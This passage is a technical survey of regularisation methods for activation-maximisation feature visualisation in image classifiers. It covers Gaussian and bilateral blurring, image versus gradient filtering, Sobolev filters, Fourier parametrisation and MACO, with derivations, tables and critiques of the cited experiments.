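In the 2016 post, Øygard applied the shrinking blur to units in several networks. Many of the images for VGG-S, which has only five convolutional layers, were easy to read. Among the 512 units in its fifth layer, he counted about 50 that seemed to respond to dog features and only one that clearly responded to cats.

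He could make little sense of some of the other images until he looked at the photographs that activated the same units. One of these units responded to out-of-focus backgrounds. Any blur constraint makes such a unit hard to interpret, because softness in the preferred image could come from the unit or from the regulariser.

The technique worked less well on deeper networks. Images for an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet were more detailed but looked unreal, with a plausible centre and seemingly random detail towards the edges. Images for VGG-16 were much harder to interpret than those for VGG-S. Øygard tentatively suggested that each layer discards details such as an object's pose. Working backwards from a unit to an image means filling in such details again at every layer, and the choices at different layers may not fit together. He suspected that this "structural noise" accumulates with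 depth but did not test the idea. If he is right, blur can only partly help, because mismatched parts of an object can be as large as the object itself.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) provides a test outside image classification. Its agents learned by trial and error to move a simulated robot arm to a target, using 64-by-64-pixel camera images.

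Even the best combination, blur with jitter and scaling, left some patterns from strided convolutions. This may be partly because the program blurs before each gradient step, so the last step's changes are never blurred.

The blur also had to remove noise from the random starting image, which differs from uniform grey by about 32, measured as the norm over all 12,288 pixel values. Each of the 20 gradient steps had a length of 0.1 on the same measure, so together they could move the image by at most 2. Without smoothing, the starting noise would have obscured what the gradient added.

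The researchers could still interpret some of the visualisations. In agents trained with randomly changing colours and textures, several second-layer units seemed to respond most strongly to the red target with a blue-green surround. But a unit's visualisation did not show how much it contributed to the agent's performance. One first-layer unit had an almost black image, yet disabling it lowered the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%.

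### The bilateral filter

Another way to keep edges is to replace the Gaussian blur with a bilateral filter, as Tyka (2016) did in *Class visualization with bilateral filters*. He credits Øygard and McDonald with the idea of using filters as regularisers.

A Gaussian blur weights each neighbouring pixel by its distance alone. A bilateral filter also takes into account how similar its colour is. If $x_p$ is the colour at position $p$, the weight of the pixel at position $q$ is

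$$w_{pq} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_p-x_q\|^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right),$$

and the new colour is the weighted average of the surrounding pixels. The width $\sigma_s$ sets how far the filter reaches, and $\sigma_r$ sets how different two colours can be before the filter stops mixing them. For example, let brightness run from 0 to 1 and let $\sigma_r = 0.1$. A neighbour that differs by 0.05 keeps 88% of its ordinary Gaussian weight, so the filter averages faint noise away. A neighbour that differs by 0.5, on the other side of an edge, keeps less than 0.001%, so the edge stays sharp.

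The same rule also preserves strong noise. If the bright and dark squares of a checkerboard differ by much more than $\sigma_r$, each pixel mixes almost only with pixels of its own colour, and the checkerboard survives. A bilateral filter should therefore work best if it acts before noise becomes strong, whereas Gaussian blur reduces a checkerboard by the same proportion at any contrast.

Tyka shows visualisations of GoogLeNet classes such as tarantula, pelican and artichoke, but gives no settings and no comparison images made with an ordinary blur. *Feature Visualization* describes the bilateral filter as only a slight improvement on blurring.

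### Repeated fragments, colours and facets

Sharper edges did not solve the other problems that Nguyen and colleagues saw in the methods of the time. Images often repeated parts of objects, showing several ostrich heads and no bodies, for example. Colours looked unnatural, and the background colour hardly varied between classes. Many images also mixed different facets of a unit, meaning the different kinds of image it responds to. A "bell pepper" unit has to respond to both red and green peppers, and an image that combines parts of each may not resemble any real pepper.

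Some existing priors addressed colour directly, with limited success. A penalty on extreme pixel values prevents glaring colours but does not make the overall palette realistic. The patch prior greatly improved colours in photographs reconstructed from a network's activations, but in activation maximisation its images still had repeated fragments and lacked detail.

The repetition follows from the objective. A gradient step can raise the activation of an "ostrich" unit by strengthening an ostrich already in the image or by starting a new one elsewhere. The gradient contains both changes, and the program cannot separate them. In preliminary experiments, very strong smoothing, from either a wide blur or a heavy total variation weight, often produced an image with a single blurry object in the centre, which suggested a way around the problem.

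The researchers built centre-biased optimisation on this observation. The first three phases have 150 iterations each. Across these phases, $\lambda$ rises from 0.001 to 0.08 and then to 2, which weakens the smoothing, while the gradient steps shrink from 11 to 6 to 1. The canvas grows by 20% each time, and the random windows stay close to its centre. Early on, large steps and strong smoothing establish one object. Later steps are too small to easily start many new objects. A fourth phase of 30 iterations sharpens only the centre, using the central 127 by 127 pixels of the gradient. In the last 10 iterations, the windows can again fall anywhere, which evens out the sharpness.

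The resulting images had far fewer repeated fragments, though the method does not guarantee a single object. Like the shrinking blur, it settles the layout under strong smoothing and then adds detail.

Nguyen and colleagues addressed colours and facets by changing the starting image. They recorded the 4,096 activations that each of a class's roughly 1,300 training photographs produced in the network's seventh layer. After reducing these to two dimensions, they divided the photographs into 10 clusters. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started activation maximisation from this average, with total variation and jitter as regularisers. Averages of 15 photographs worked better than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200, although the paper does not show these tests.

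This produced separate images of, for example, a single red pepper and a group of green ones, with more natural colours and fewer scattered parts. For the "milk can" class, centre-biased optimisation alone had produced a can without a setting. Starting from an average image with a blurry brown surface produced a can on a table. Adding the centre bias to mean-image initialisation did not substantially improve the results further, perhaps because the average image already suggests a central object.

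The researchers offer two explanations for the effect. The average image may supply a rough layout of colours, or it may contain faint copies of the original photographs, one or more of which the search then recovers. To investigate, they started the search from blends of two photographs that showed different facets. It usually produced one facet or the other instead of a mixture, but it produced a whole pepper when it started from a stuffed pepper or a cut-open one. They do not consider these observations conclusive.

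A good starting image can also produce a result that activates another unit more strongly than the chosen one. Some images for the "grocery store" unit showed rows of fruit, and the network classified them as "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than as "grocery store".

By contrast, for some units in the sixth layer, the search produced nearly the same picture from very different starting images. For one unit, it kept producing something like a turtle with goggles, even when it started from an average of human faces or cars.

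Mean-image initialisation also uses information from photographs. It starts from an average of 15 similar ones, which is already a blurry picture of the class, with realistic colours in roughly the right places. Blurring keeps the broad patterns in an image but uses no photographs to choose them. Part of the difference in colour and layout between the two methods' images therefore comes from the photographs, not from better regularisation.

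## Blurring the image or the gradient, 2018

Accounts of Øygard's method differ on whether he blurred the whole image or only the gradient. The choice has a large effect over many steps. In *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) described both methods in one framework. They also proposed a filter that keeps more fine detail than a Gaussian, and compared it with Gaussian blur and total variation.

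They class Øygard's method as image blurring, which matches his code. Their example of gradient blurring is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, but the method in that paper blurred the image after each gradient step.

### The two updates

Let $x_t$ be the image after $t$ steps and $g_t$ the gradient of the activation at that image. Write $G_\sigma * x$ for the image $x$ after a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$. Image blurring acts on the old image and the new gradient step together:

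$$x_{t+1} = G_\sigma * (x_t + \eta\, g_t).$$

Gradient blurring acts only on the new step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, G_\sigma * g_t.$$

Baust and colleagues call image blurring "elastic demons" and gradient blurring "fluid demons". The names come from "demons", a family of algorithms for image registration, which aligns two images by estimating how far each point has to move. *Demons registration for 2D empirical wavelet transforms* (2024) describes a version that smooths each new update to the displacements and then the displacements as a whole.

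An elastic body pulls back for as long as it is deformed, whereas a viscous fluid resists only the speed of a deformation and stays in whatever shape it reaches. Similarly, blurring the image keeps flattening everything already in it, while blurring the gradient only limits what each step can add.

Writing out several steps makes the difference explicit. After two steps of image blurring,

$$x_2 = G_\sigma * G_\sigma * x_0 + \eta\, G_\sigma * G_\sigma * g_0 + \eta\, G_\sigma * g_1.$$

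The starting image and the first gradient have gone through two blurs and the latest gradient through one. Since the variances of successive blurs add up, the result after $n$ steps is

$$x_n = G_{\sigma\sqrt{n}} * x_0 + \eta \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} G_{\sigma\sqrt{n-i}} * g_i.$$

With gradient blurring, every contribution goes through exactly one blur, whatever its age:

$$x_n = x_0 + \eta\, G_\sigma * \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} g_i.$$

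Baust and colleagues give blur widths of $n\sigma$ and $(n-i)\sigma$, but the correct widths are $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$ and $\sqrt{n-i}\,\sigma$. Two blurs of width $\sigma$ combine into one of width $1.41\sigma$. They assume the two are roughly equivalent to one blur of width $2\sigma$, and add in a footnote that this is exact for continuous images. The error grows with the length of the run. After 160 blurs of width 1, the total width is about 12.6 pixels, not 160. On an image 224 pixels wide, a blur of width 160 would leave little more than the average colour.

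The pixel grid does not cause the discrepancy. Sampled Gaussians follow the rule for variances only approximately, but *Approximation properties relative to continuous scale space for hybrid discretizations* (2024) describes a discrete counterpart of the Gaussian that follows it exactly.

The mistake does not affect the experiments, because the program applies one blur after another. The researchers' main conclusion, that image blurring smooths old content more than new content, also holds. They describe this smoothing as exponential, which is correct for the amplitude of a stripe pattern, since each blur multiplies that amplitude by the same factor.

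### Consequences over a long run

In the earlier model with a constant gradient, image blurring with a width of 1 eventually makes the 32-pixel stripes almost 19 times as strong as the 8-pixel stripes. With gradient blurring, the ratio is 1.3 after both one step and 1,000 steps, because both patterns grow at a constant rate. Gradient blurring therefore removes the finest noise from each step but favours broad shapes much less than image blurring does.

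Blurring the gradient also leaves the starting image unblurred. If the run starts from random noise, that noise stays in the image unless the gradient cancels it, and a blurred gradient has hardly any of the fine detail needed to do that. Starting from a faint or uniform image avoids the problem, as does blurring the final image.

Unlike image blurring, gradient blurring has the same stopping points as unconstrained ascent. The image stops changing only when $G_\sigma * g = 0$, and since an ideal Gaussian weakens every frequency but removes none completely, this happens only when $g$ itself is zero. A small enough step along the blurred gradient also still raises the activation. Gradient blurring thus changes the path of the search but not its objective. The path matters because the activation has many local maxima and the run usually ends before reaching any of them.

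Blurring the image changes where the optimisation stops. The image stops changing when each blur exactly undoes the preceding gradient step, even though the activation could still rise without the blur. Baust and colleagues call this kind of constraint explicit because it amounts to adding a penalty to the objective.

### Image blurring as a penalty

According to Baust and colleagues, image blurring is equivalent to a penalty on squared image gradients. "Gradient" has a different meaning here. The image gradient, $\nabla x$, measures how quickly brightness changes from one point of the image to the next and has nothing to do with the network. The penalty is

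$$E(x) = \frac{1}{2}\int \|\nabla x\|^2,$$

the continuous version of adding up the squared differences between adjacent pixels.

To see the connection with blur, suppose that an image changes continuously in whatever direction lowers $E$ fastest. A small change $v$ to the image changes $E$ by

$$\int \nabla x \cdot \nabla v = -\int (\Delta x)\, v,$$

where $\Delta x$, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. (The step is an integration by parts and ignores the image border.) The direction of fastest descent is therefore $\Delta x$, and the image follows

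$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial s} = \Delta x,$$

where $s$ is the time spent descending. As Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2021) note in *Implicit Regularization Effects of the Sobolev Norms in Image Processing*, this is the heat equation, which describes how differences in temperature even out.

Taking the Laplacian of stripes with angular frequency $\omega$ multiplies their amplitude by $-\omega^2$, so descending on $E$ for a time $s$ multiplies the amplitude by $e^{-\omega^2 s}$. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies it by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, so one blur is exactly equivalent to descending on $E$ for a time $s = \sigma^2/2$.

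The equivalence becomes approximate when blurs alternate with ascent steps. Ascent on a penalised objective follows the activation and the penalty at the same time. The alternating program first takes a full step towards higher activation, ignoring smoothness, and then smooths the result, ignoring activation. By the time it calculates the next gradient, the blur has changed the image. If both the steps and the blurs are very small, this makes little difference, and the program approximately maximises

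$$a(x) - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta}E(x).$$

For larger blurs, one can work out the penalty that the program actually applies. Let $X$ be the amplitude of a stripe pattern in the image and $A$ its amplitude in the gradient of the activation. Once the image has stopped changing,

$$X = e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\,(X + \eta A),$$

and therefore

$$A = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(e^{\sigma^2\omega^2/2} - 1\right)X.$$

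This is the condition for a maximum under a squared penalty that weights each frequency by the factor in front of $X$. Sinha and Chaudhury (2024), in *On the Strong Convexity of PnP Regularization using Linear Denoisers*, give a general version for image reconstruction, covering any symmetric linear filter that multiplies each pattern by a factor between 0 and 1. Their proofs that programs using such filters converge assume a much simpler objective than the activation of a neural network, so they do not apply to activation maximisation.

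The exponential can be expanded as a series:

$$e^{\sigma^2\omega^2/2} - 1 = \frac{\sigma^2\omega^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2\omega^2}{2}\right)^2 + \dots$$

The first term is the penalty on squared image gradients. The later terms penalise second, third and higher derivatives. Nielsen, Florack and Deriche, in *Regularization, Scale-Space, and Edge Detection Filters*, show that a Gaussian blur corresponds to a penalty on derivatives of every order. The extra terms hardly matter for broad shapes but dominate for fine detail, as these weights for $\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 1$ show:

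| Period of the stripes | Penalty weight of Gaussian image blurring | Squared-gradient term alone |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.0195 | 0.0193 |
| 8 pixels | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 4 pixels | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 pixels | 138 | 4.9 |

Image blurring therefore penalises the finest stripes about 28 times as heavily as the equivalence suggests.

The penalty has a factor of $1/\eta$, so halving the step size doubles the penalty. This is why blur had more influence with smaller gradient steps in the 2014 experiments. When the gradient is blurred instead, a smaller step only slows the search.

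Filtering is more stable than following the gradient of the penalty directly. In a checkerboard whose pixels alternate between $v$ and $-v$, every pixel differs from its four neighbours by $2v$, so the gradient of the squared penalty there is $8v$ in size. A penalty step of 0.5, which corresponds to a blur of width 1, subtracts $4v$ and turns $v$ into $-3v$. The step inverts the checkerboard and triples its contrast, and each further step does the same. A blur of any width can only weaken the pattern. Baust and colleagues give this stability as a reason to prefer filters.

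### The Sobolev filter

The researchers wanted a filter as easy to apply as a Gaussian blur but that softened the image less. They got one by redefining the gradient.

The gradient is the direction in which the activation rises fastest for a change of a given size, so it depends on how one measures size. The ordinary measure adds up the squares of the changes to all pixels, and a smooth change counts the same as a rough one. Mathematicians express such a measure through an inner product, a rule for multiplying two images to get a number. The ordinary inner product of $v$ and $w$ is $\int v\,w$. The Sobolev inner product adds a term for roughness:

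$$\langle v, w\rangle_{H^1} = \int v\,w + \gamma\int \nabla v\cdot\nabla w,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much roughness counts. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a change made up of 2-pixel stripes has a squared size almost six times that of an equally strong change that is uniform across the image.

If $g$ is the ordinary gradient, the Sobolev gradient $h$ is the image for which

$$\langle h, v\rangle_{H^1} = \int g\,v$$

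for every possible change $v$. Integrating by parts turns the left-hand side into $\int (h - \gamma\Delta h)\,v$. Since the equation has to hold for every $v$,

$$h - \gamma\Delta h = g.$$

At each frequency, the term $-\gamma\Delta h$ is $\gamma\omega^2$ times $h$. The Sobolev gradient is therefore the ordinary gradient after a filter with the response

$$S(\omega) = \frac{1}{1 + \gamma\omega^2}.$$

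The filter does not depend on the image, so the program can compute its kernel once, by solving the equation for a single bright pixel, and then apply it like a blur. A Gaussian-blurred gradient is also a gradient under a different inner product, whose penalty rises much more steeply with frequency. Both are examples of preconditioning, which means rescaling the gradient before each step. Methods in frequency space also use preconditioning.

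A Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$ and a Sobolev filter with $\gamma = 0.5$ treat broad patterns alike, since both responses are close to $1 - \omega^2/2$ at low frequencies. They differ for fine detail:

| Period of the stripes | Gaussian, $\sigma = 1$ | Sobolev, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 8 pixels | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 4 pixels | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 2 pixels | 0.007 | 0.17 |

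The Sobolev filter lets through about 23 times as much of the finest stripes as the Gaussian does. On a real pixel grid, where differences between neighbouring pixels replace derivatives, it keeps even more of them, about a third. It keeps more because of the shape of its kernel. A wide Gaussian has a rounded top, so a pixel's nearest neighbours count almost as much as the pixel itself. In one dimension, the Sobolev kernel has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides.

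This extra detail can be sharp edges or noise, and the filter affects both in the same way. If the gradient had the 17-fold bias towards fine patterns that the first-layer hypothesis allows, the finest stripes would still be about three times as strong as the 32-pixel stripes after a Sobolev filter with $\gamma = 0.5$. After a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 1$, they would be about an eighth as strong.

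The program can also apply the Sobolev filter to the whole image. Replacing the Gaussian response in the earlier calculation with $S(\omega)$ gives a penalty weight of $\gamma\omega^2/\eta$, which is the penalty on squared image gradients with no higher-order terms. The equivalence that Baust and colleagues state for the Gaussian therefore holds exactly for their Sobolev filter.

Scherzer and Weickert (1998), in *Relations between regularization and diffusion filtering*, show that, in general, one round of regularisation is a single coarse time step of a diffusion process, and many small rounds approximate the process itself. Here, one Sobolev filter is a coarse step of the heat equation, and many successive weak ones approach a Gaussian blur. When a program filters the whole image at every step, the oldest content therefore looks much as it would after Gaussian blurring. The two filters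 differ mainly in their effect on content from the latest steps.

Repeated filtering also partly compensates for the filter's weak suppression of fine detail. In the constant-gradient model with $\gamma = 0.5$, filtering the whole image makes the 32-pixel stripes about 250 times as strong as the finest ones. If the gradient were biased 17-fold towards fine detail, they would still be about 15 times as strong. Applying the same filter to that gradient alone would leave the finest stripes stronger than the 32-pixel ones.

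(The formulas make Sobolev filtering of the gradient an implicit constraint, one that changes the measure of size, and Sobolev filtering of the image an explicit one. The summary table by Baust and colleagues lists them the other way round, which also contradicts their text.)

### Crabs and daisies

For their experiments, the researchers combined both kinds of filtering in one update:

$$x_{t+1} = K_e * (x_t + \eta\, K_f * g_t).$$

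Here $K_f$ filters the gradient and $K_e$ filters the image. Either filter can be used alone, and Baust and colleagues call the version with both "fluid-elastic".

They first made preferred images for the "king crab" class of VGG19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier. They tried gradient filtering, image filtering and the combined scheme, each with both a Gaussian and a Sobolev filter. Every run used 160 steps, a step size of 5 and filters of 11 by 11 pixels. They used only two pixels of jitter and kept the image at one size, so that other regularisers would not obscure the effect of the filters.

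The Sobolev filter gave crisper details than the Gaussian in all three schemes. Gradient filtering produced only fine details, while image filtering and the combined scheme produced both coarse and fine ones. This matches the unrolled formulas, in which only filtering the image builds up broad shapes. The images with coarse structure seemed to show people in the background holding the crab, as some ImageNet photographs do. If so, the fine-detail images left out something the network associates with the class.

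The comparison of the two filters is less clear because the researchers matched them by size in pixels, not by how strongly they smooth. They adjusted $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ so that the entries of each kernel fell to 0.0001 near the edge of the filter. They report the filter sizes but not the values of $\sigma$ and $\gamma$. If the edge of an 11-by-11 filter is 5 pixels from the centre, the rule gives a $\sigma$ of about 1.4 and a $\gamma$ between 0.4 and 0.5. The Sobolev filter would need a $\gamma$ of about 0.9 to have the same effect on broad patterns as this Gaussian.

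With the sizes matched, the Sobolev filter smooths less at every frequency. It keeps nearly 80% of the 8-pixel stripes, while the Gaussian keeps less than 60%. Some of the extra crispness may therefore come from weaker smoothing rather than the filter's shape. A slightly narrower Gaussian might have looked sharper too, but the researchers did not show one.

Another experiment compared the Sobolev schemes with total variation on the "daisy" class in three classifiers, VGG19 and the more recent ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The filters measured 9 by 9 pixels, and the runs had 160, 236 and 168 steps respectively. In all three networks, image filtering and the combined scheme produced images with a wider range of scales than gradient filtering or total variation did. The two newer networks were somewhat harder to visualise with the older methods. Baust and colleagues suggest that these networks have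 more complex gradients, which need more sophisticated regularisation.

The researchers repeated the daisy experiment with random shifts of up to 30% of the image size and with octaves, in which the program enlarged the image by 10% and then 20% during the run. Neither addition improved the images significantly. They think that repeated smoothing may already have the same effect.

The step sizes complicate this test. For DenseNet121, the step size was 5 in the first octave, 0.05 in the second and 0.02 in the third. If the gradients stayed about the same size, the penalty implied by image filtering would have been 100 times as strong in the second octave as in the first, and 250 times as strong in the third. The last 68 steps would then have smoothed the image much more than they added to it, whereas with gradient filtering the smaller steps would only have changed the image more slowly.

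### Reconstructions judged by a second network

The only numerical test in the paper uses a different task, feature inversion. The program records the activations that a photograph produces in some layer, then searches for an image that reproduces them. Since the photograph's class is known, one can use a classifier to check whether the reconstruction still shows that class.

Baust and colleagues chose one random photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They reconstructed each photograph from a late layer of VGG19 and had DenseNet121 classify the result, then swapped the networks and repeated the test. Using a separate classifier makes the test harder to pass with patterns that only the first network recognises. Each reconstruction took 300 steps with a step size of 20, and the Sobolev schemes used 11-by-11 filters. Top-1 accuracy in the table is the percentage of reconstructions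 for which the classifier's first choice was correct, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the correct class was among its first five choices.

| Method | VGG19 to DenseNet121, top-1 | VGG19 to DenseNet121, top-5 | DenseNet121 to VGG19, top-1 | DenseNet121 to VGG19, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 65.7% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Sobolev filter on the gradient | 43.5% | 67.3% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
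| Sobolev filters on both gradient and image | 13.8% | 30.6% | 10.4% | 21.6% |

Total variation and Sobolev gradient filtering did about equally well for reconstructions from VGG19. They differed by half a percentage point, or only five photographs, and the order was reversed for top-5 accuracy. This supports the researchers' claim that Sobolev gradient filtering is a convenient alternative to total variation, since it needs only a convolution at each step.

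The combined scheme did far worse on these reconstructions but was the best method in the other direction, where its lead of 104 correct images against 59 and 45 is unlikely to be due to chance. Baust and colleagues attribute the reversal to depth, saying that total variation and gradient filtering suit the relatively shallow VGG19 but not DenseNet121. This is possibly because extra smoothing removes useful detail when the gradient is fairly clean, but mostly noise when it is not. The experiment does not isolate this effect, because swapping the networks also changes the layer and the classifier used to evaluate the result.

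All three methods did poorly on DenseNet121. Even the best one kept the correct class in only about one in ten photographs, compared with one in a thousand for random guessing. The researchers also inspected longer, 2,000-step reconstructions from DenseNet121. Gradient filtering left many high-frequency features and total variation preserved some structure, while they judged the combined scheme's results the smoothest and most natural.

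The table has no row for Gaussian blur, so it cannot show whether the Sobolev filter is better. It also has no row for image filtering alone, so it cannot separate the effects of filtering the image and filtering twice.

Success at reconstruction is also weak evidence about preferred images. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the VGG19 layer in this test has about 100,000 activations, and matching them all determines much of the reconstruction. A preferred image only has to raise one number, so the regulariser has far more influence on the result. The claim that Sobolev filtering gives sharper preferred images than Gaussian blur therefore rests on visual inspection of the king crab images, which come from one class of one network and from filters of unequal strength.

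## Optimising in frequency space: Fourier parametrisation and MACO

Blurring the gradient multiplies each of its frequencies by a fixed factor. Storing the image as frequency coefficients and running gradient ascent on those can have a similar effect without a blur. *Feature Visualization* popularised this approach, called Fourier parametrisation.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wanted an alternative to blur and total variation because, they argued, both discourage edges as well as noise. They made their own images using random transformations and a change of variables for both spatial frequency and colour.

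### Random transformations

A pattern that activates a unit only at one exact position on the pixel grid is probably noise. Transformation robustness exploits this. Before each gradient calculation, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random, so that the search maximises the average activation

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,[\,a(\tau(x))\,],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. Jitter is the simplest case. According to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations are very effective, especially in combination with a regulariser for high frequencies.

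Rotation and scaling do more than jitter because they move different parts of the image by different distances. Enlarging an image by 5% moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by 5 pixels, and rotating it by 5 degrees moves the same point by almost 9. Both distances span several periods of the finest stripes, so the stripes mostly cancel, as they do under jitter, but differently in each part of the image.

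This method still causes some blur because, after a rotation, most points fall between pixels, and programs usually calculate their values by averaging the nearest pixels. Halfway between two pixels, this averaging completely removes stripes that repeat every two pixels.

For most of their images, Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps. At each step, they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

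### The change of variables

Let $X(\omega)$ be the Fourier coefficient of the image at frequency $\omega$. This is a complex number whose size is the amplitude of a stripe pattern and whose angle is its phase, which fixes where the stripes lie. Instead of $X$, the program stores a variable $z$ with

$$X(\omega) = s(\omega)\,z(\omega),$$

where $s(\omega)$ is a fixed positive number, larger for broad patterns than for fine ones. At each step the program multiplies $z$ by $s$, converts the result to pixels with an inverse Fourier transform and runs the network on it.

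Let $A(\omega)$ be the coefficient of the ordinary pixel gradient at the same frequency. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $s(\omega)A(\omega)$, apart from a constant that depends on how one defines the transform. A plain gradient step therefore changes $z$ by $\eta\,s(\omega)A(\omega)$, and the image by

$$\Delta X(\omega) = s(\omega)\,\Delta z(\omega) = \eta\,s(\omega)^2 A(\omega).$$

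The gradient is multiplied by $s$ when it passes back to $z$, and the resulting update is multiplied by $s$ again when $z$ becomes an image. This is equivalent to filtering the gradient with the response $s^2$ and then taking an ordinary gradient step. Like gradient blurring, it filters each contribution once and doesn't smooth it again in later steps. Since $s$ is nowhere zero, the search has the same stopping points as without this scaling.

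Olah and colleagues chose the scaling so that all frequencies have equal energy in photographs. The article gives no formula, but amplitudes in photographs fall roughly as $1/f$, so $s = 1/f$ has this effect. A program has to cap $s$ at frequency zero, where it would be infinite. The equivalent gradient filter is a power law, $1/f^2$. The table compares this filter with a Gaussian blur of width 1, applied to the gradient or to the whole image. The table assumes a constant gradient that contains all frequencies equally, and gives the strength of each pattern relative to stripes with a period of 32 pixels.

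| Period of the stripes | Gradient blurring | Fourier parametrisation, plain steps | Image blurring, after a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 pixels | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.054 |
| 4 pixels | 0.30 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 2 pixels | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |

For broad and medium patterns, Fourier parametrisation is much closer to image blurring than to gradient blurring, because the effect of repeated image blurring also follows $1/f^2$ at low frequencies. Image blurring takes about 155 steps to reach this balance for the 32-pixel stripes, whereas Fourier parametrisation has it from the first step. Fourier parametrisation also leaves the finest stripes about 28 times as strong as image blurring does, which strengthens both edges and noise.

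The starting image also changes. Random values of $z$ with equal average size give an image that has the $1/f$ amplitudes of a photograph and looks like soft clouds, whereas independent random pixels look like static.

Fourier coefficients are used because they remove the correlation between neighbouring pixels. In a large collection of photographs, a pixel resembles its left-hand neighbour about equally closely everywhere in the frame, so the correlation between two pixels depends mostly on the distance and direction between them. Switching to Fourier coefficients removes correlation of this kind. *Feature Visualization* describes the coefficients as independent, but strictly they are only uncorrelated, since an edge requires the phases of many coefficients to align at one place.

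### Decorrelated colours

The Fourier transform does not remove correlations between colours. The red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, because a change in lighting affects all three. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training photographs and applied the same idea of rescaling variables to colour.

Let $C$ be the 3-by-3 covariance matrix of the colours. A Cholesky decomposition finds a matrix $L$ with $C = LL^{T}$. The program stores a variable $u$ and calculates the colour as $Lu$. If $g$ is the gradient for the three colour values, a plain step in $u$ changes the colour by

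$$\eta\,LL^{T}g = \eta\,Cg.$$

If, for example, each colour channel has a variance of 1 and each pair of channels has a correlation of 0.9, the matrix $C$ multiplies a change in brightness by 2.8 and a change that trades one colour for another by 0.1. The search then moves 28 times as readily towards lighter or darker colours as towards stronger tints, which should limit glaring colours. Gaussian blur doesn't have this effect because it treats each colour channel separately.

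Both changes of variables are based only on very simple measurements of photographs, namely how quickly amplitude falls with frequency and how strongly the three colour channels are correlated.

### The effect of Adam

The equivalence with a $1/f^2$ filter holds only for plain gradient steps. Olah and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.05. For each variable, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size. If the gradient stays constant, the variable moves by about $\eta$ per step, whatever the gradient's size.

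The factor $s$ in the gradient then cancels, and only the one from converting $z$ into an image remains:

$$|\Delta X(\omega)| \approx \eta\,s(\omega).$$

With $s = 1/f$, Adam gives the image the same $1/f$ amplitudes as a photograph. The 2-pixel stripes are 1/16 as strong as the 32-pixel stripes, compared with 1/256 for plain gradient steps. A 17-fold bias towards fine detail, which the first-layer hypothesis of Yosinski and colleagues allows, would make no difference, because Adam's step size does not depend on the size of a steady gradient. Patterns whose gradient keeps changing direction grow more slowly, because the running average of that gradient stays small.

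Adam acts very differently on pixels, moving each one that has a steady gradient by about the same amount. This resembles steepest ascent under the L∞ norm, which measures a change by the largest difference at any pixel. *Feature Visualization* shows that steepest ascent under this norm increases high frequencies. The result of comparing Fourier parametrisation with blur can therefore depend on the optimiser as well as the methods.

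### A regulariser or a faster route

The approach grew out of Mordvintsev's finding that evening out the strength of the gradient's frequency bands radically changed the images. Olah recast this as adaptive gradient ascent in different variables. The researchers judged the decorrelated images much better and found that they developed faster, but warned that the settings make a fair comparison difficult.

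"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) leaves open whether the Fourier parametrisation only speeds up the search or also steers it to different maxima. Gradient ascent on pixels kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, so it had not converged, which suggests a difference in speed. But the Fourier parametrisation also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other regulariser was off.

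The two explanations are compatible, since a search can be faster and also reach a different local maximum. Either way, the scaling sets no limit on fine detail. If the gradient keeps pushing a high frequency in the same direction, that frequency keeps growing in the image, though more slowly than a low one.

### Fixed amplitudes

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, tested the Fourier method on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They made ten preferred images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that, on average, these had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and suggest that the low-frequency scaling no longer works in very deep networks.

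Their method, MACO, prevents the build-up by fixing the amplitude at every frequency. It writes each Fourier coefficient as

$$X(\omega) = r(\omega)\,e^{i\varphi(\omega)},$$

where $r$ is the amplitude and $\varphi$ the phase. The program measures the average of $r$ over the ImageNet photographs once and never changes it. Gradient ascent adjusts only the phases, which halves the number of variables and removes the need to choose a penalty weight or a frequency scaling.

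MACO uses only two random transformations. One adds noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, and the other enlarges a crop that covers 25% of the image on average. Each run takes 256 steps with NAdam, a variant of Adam.

Fel and colleagues justify fixing the amplitudes with studies in which people recognised objects mainly from phase. The evidence is less uniform than they suggest, since the title of one paper they cite describes rapid scene categorisation as "an amplitude-based process". But fixing the amplitudes works whether or not people rely mainly on phase, as long as photographs with different content have similar average spectra.

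### Edges under a fixed spectrum

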